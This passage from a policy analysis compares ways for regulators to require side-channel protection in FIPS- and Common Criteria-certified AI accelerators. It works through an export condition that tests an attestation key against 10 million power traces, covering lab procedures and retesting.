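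Passing a side-channel test can also mislead buyers. Saarinen, who wrote about the ISO tests while at the post-quantum cryptography company PQShield, describes them as a "least common denominator" and warns that a pass can't be converted into a Common Criteria rating. A buyer who sees a pass on a certificate may not ask how many traces the laboratory used, whereas "N/A" at least gives the buyer a reason to ask questions. Certificates could avoid much of this problem by stating the number of traces, where the laboratory measured and what it tried.

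### Comparing the options

Regulators can require side-channel protection in several ways, some of which leave the low levels of FIPS 140-3 unchanged. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Option | Leaks it would catch | Who would pay | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for all modules | Those above a low common standard | Every vendor, including software developers | Agreement on a test that suits software |
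| Rule for hardware modules only | Those above a low common standard | All hardware vendors, including small ones | NIST's unfinished test metrics |
| Timing protection at low levels, power analysis higher up | Timing leaks only, for a Level 2 accelerator | Most vendors, but modestly | A change to the standard |
| Higher rating in one area | Those the approved test can detect | Vendors who want the rating | NIST's unfinished test metrics |
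| Accelerator profile under Common Criteria | The widest range, including faults | Accelerator makers | Agreement on the profile, then long evaluations |
| Condition in procurement or export licences | Whatever the condition specifies | Vendors who sell under it | Writing the rule and finding qualified laboratories |

Requiring side-channel protection for all modules is the least attractive option. A NIST standard strict enough to stop an accelerator's owner would add a large cost to thousands of products that don't face such an attacker, while one lenient enough for every product would delay the owner by only a few hours. Limiting the requirement to hardware would avoid the problem with software, but products as different as an H100 and a cockpit voice recorder would still have to meet the same trace limit.

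There are stronger reasons to require timing protection. Constant-time code is well understood and software developers can use it too, although laboratories would have to test it on particular processors. The STMicroelectronics TPM that leaked its key in 2019 had a Level 2 certificate, so a rule at that level would have given the laboratory a reason to look for the leak. To find it, the laboratory would still have needed to sort the timings by the right secret. The rule would also prevent the fastest kind of mass extraction, in which a smuggler runs software on all their servers at once, but the smuggler could still use a probe.

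A higher rating in one area would let vendors offer more protection without meeting every Level 3 requirement. Apple already does this for physical security with its "SL2/PHY3" key stores, and an accelerator could be rated Level 2 overall and Level 3 for non-invasive security. This would suit vendors with demanding customers, and nobody else would have to pay for it. Testing for a voluntary rating wouldn't find leaks in chips whose makers didn't apply, so a regulator would still have to require the rating.

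Under a Common Criteria profile (a standard set of requirements for one type of product), evaluators would attack the chip and could use fault injection. The regulator could also tell them to assume that the attacker owns the chip and has unlimited time. This is the most thorough option and doesn't depend on NIST finishing its test metrics. But governments and vendors would have to agree on the profile, each evaluation would take months, and certified chips could still leak, as EUCLEAK showed.

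Smart cards suggest that customers can get side-channel protection without waiting for FIPS to require it. An estimated 4 billion cryptographic products with protection against power analysis would ship in 2009, according to Route Fifty's *New crypto standard to require protection against power analysis* (2009). FIPS didn't require the protection, and most of the products were smart-card chips. Mastercard and Visa ran their own security certification schemes, which probably helped. But FPGA makers, whose chips mostly lacked the protection, began planning to add it when they expected FIPS 140-3 to require it.

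For accelerators, the customer could be a government that buys them or an agency that licenses their export. A vendor usually sells the same chip at home and abroad, so an export condition could also improve the chips it sells at home. If the US Commerce Department required a finished certificate for export, the requirement could delay a new chip by more than two years. The department could avoid this delay by accepting a laboratory's report before the CMVP has finished its review.

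These options can also be combined. NIST could define the test and the rating, and a licence condition could require accelerator makers to obtain the rating.

### A Level 2 accelerator with a tested attestation key

Suppose a regulator allows exports of an accelerator with a Level 2 certificate only if its attestation key also resists side-channel attacks using 10 million traces. At one report per second, collecting that many traces takes 116 days per chip. A smuggler with 2,400 chips and 100 laboratory benches would need about seven and a half years to extract every key.

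The regulator would first have to define what the number means. The certification condition should specify where the laboratory measures, including the supply line on the board and the surface of the package with the heat sink removed. The chip should fail if the laboratory recovers the key or narrows it down enough for a computer to finish the search. The condition also needs a limit for the device identity key, which is more valuable but slower to attack. At the assumed 720 resets a day, an owner could collect about 1.3 million traces in five years, so 1.3 million would be a sensible minimum.

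The vendor would then draw a tight boundary around the root of trust. The CMVP's guidance on "sub-chip" subsystems allows a vendor to certify part of a chip, and Micron has two such modules on the testing list. A Japanese committee on tamper resistance warned NIST, in its comments on the 2007 draft, that some ways of drawing the boundary make a side-channel attack easier. The vendor would also supply special samples and test firmware, and would have to show that the test firmware uses the same circuits and protections as the firmware it sells.

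The laboratory would carry out the normal Level 2 tests and then the additional work:

1. It records 10 million signatures. At an assumed 200 per second, this takes about 14 hours. If each trace has a million points of one byte, the recordings fill 10 terabytes.
2. It tests the traces for leakage, sorting them by the private key and by k, the random number used for each signature. With a million points per trace and a 5% risk of each kind of error, it could detect an effect size of about 0.0045, less than half the Level 4 target in the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 17825.
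3. It tries to recover the key, using the best published attacks and the vendor's design documents.
4. It does the same for the identity key, with firmware that repeats the start-up signature without a full reset.
5. It reports the results with the number of traces, the measuring positions and any leaks it couldn't exploit.

A second laboratory could repeat the leakage test on the same samples. This would partly meet Atlan's demand for consistent results, though the attempts to recover the key would still depend on the evaluators' skill.

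The regulator would decide whether to accept the report, and for how long. After TPM-Fail, researchers cut the number of signatures the attack needed from about 40,000 to 900. The same proportional improvement here would cut 10 million traces to about 225,000, and the smuggler with 100 benches could extract all 2,400 keys in about two months. The regulator should require a new test every few years or after an important new attack. A failed retest could stop further exports but wouldn't fix the chips already abroad, so it makes sense to start with a generous margin.

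None of these steps requires a scientific discovery, but the CMVP can't record the result as a Level 3 rating for non-invasive security until NIST finishes Schaffer's draft of the test metrics. Until then, the vendor could describe its countermeasures under "mitigation of other attacks", but the certificate would not show that the key had met the 10-million-trace limit.

The regulator could get around this by asking for the laboratory's report separately from the certificate. It would need legal authority, and the June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't mention resistance to key extraction. It would also need the vendor's cooperation. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all exclude at least some physical attacks from the protection they promise, and a company has little reason to volunteer for a test that could show its chips leak unless doing so gives it access to an export market.

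If the CMVP adopts the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, it will have another opportunity to require side-channel protection. According to atsec, that edition introduces requirements for device attestation and leaves some of the details to national guidance. The CMVP's guidance on how a module should sign reports about itself could also specify how well the module must protect the signing key from side-channel attacks.
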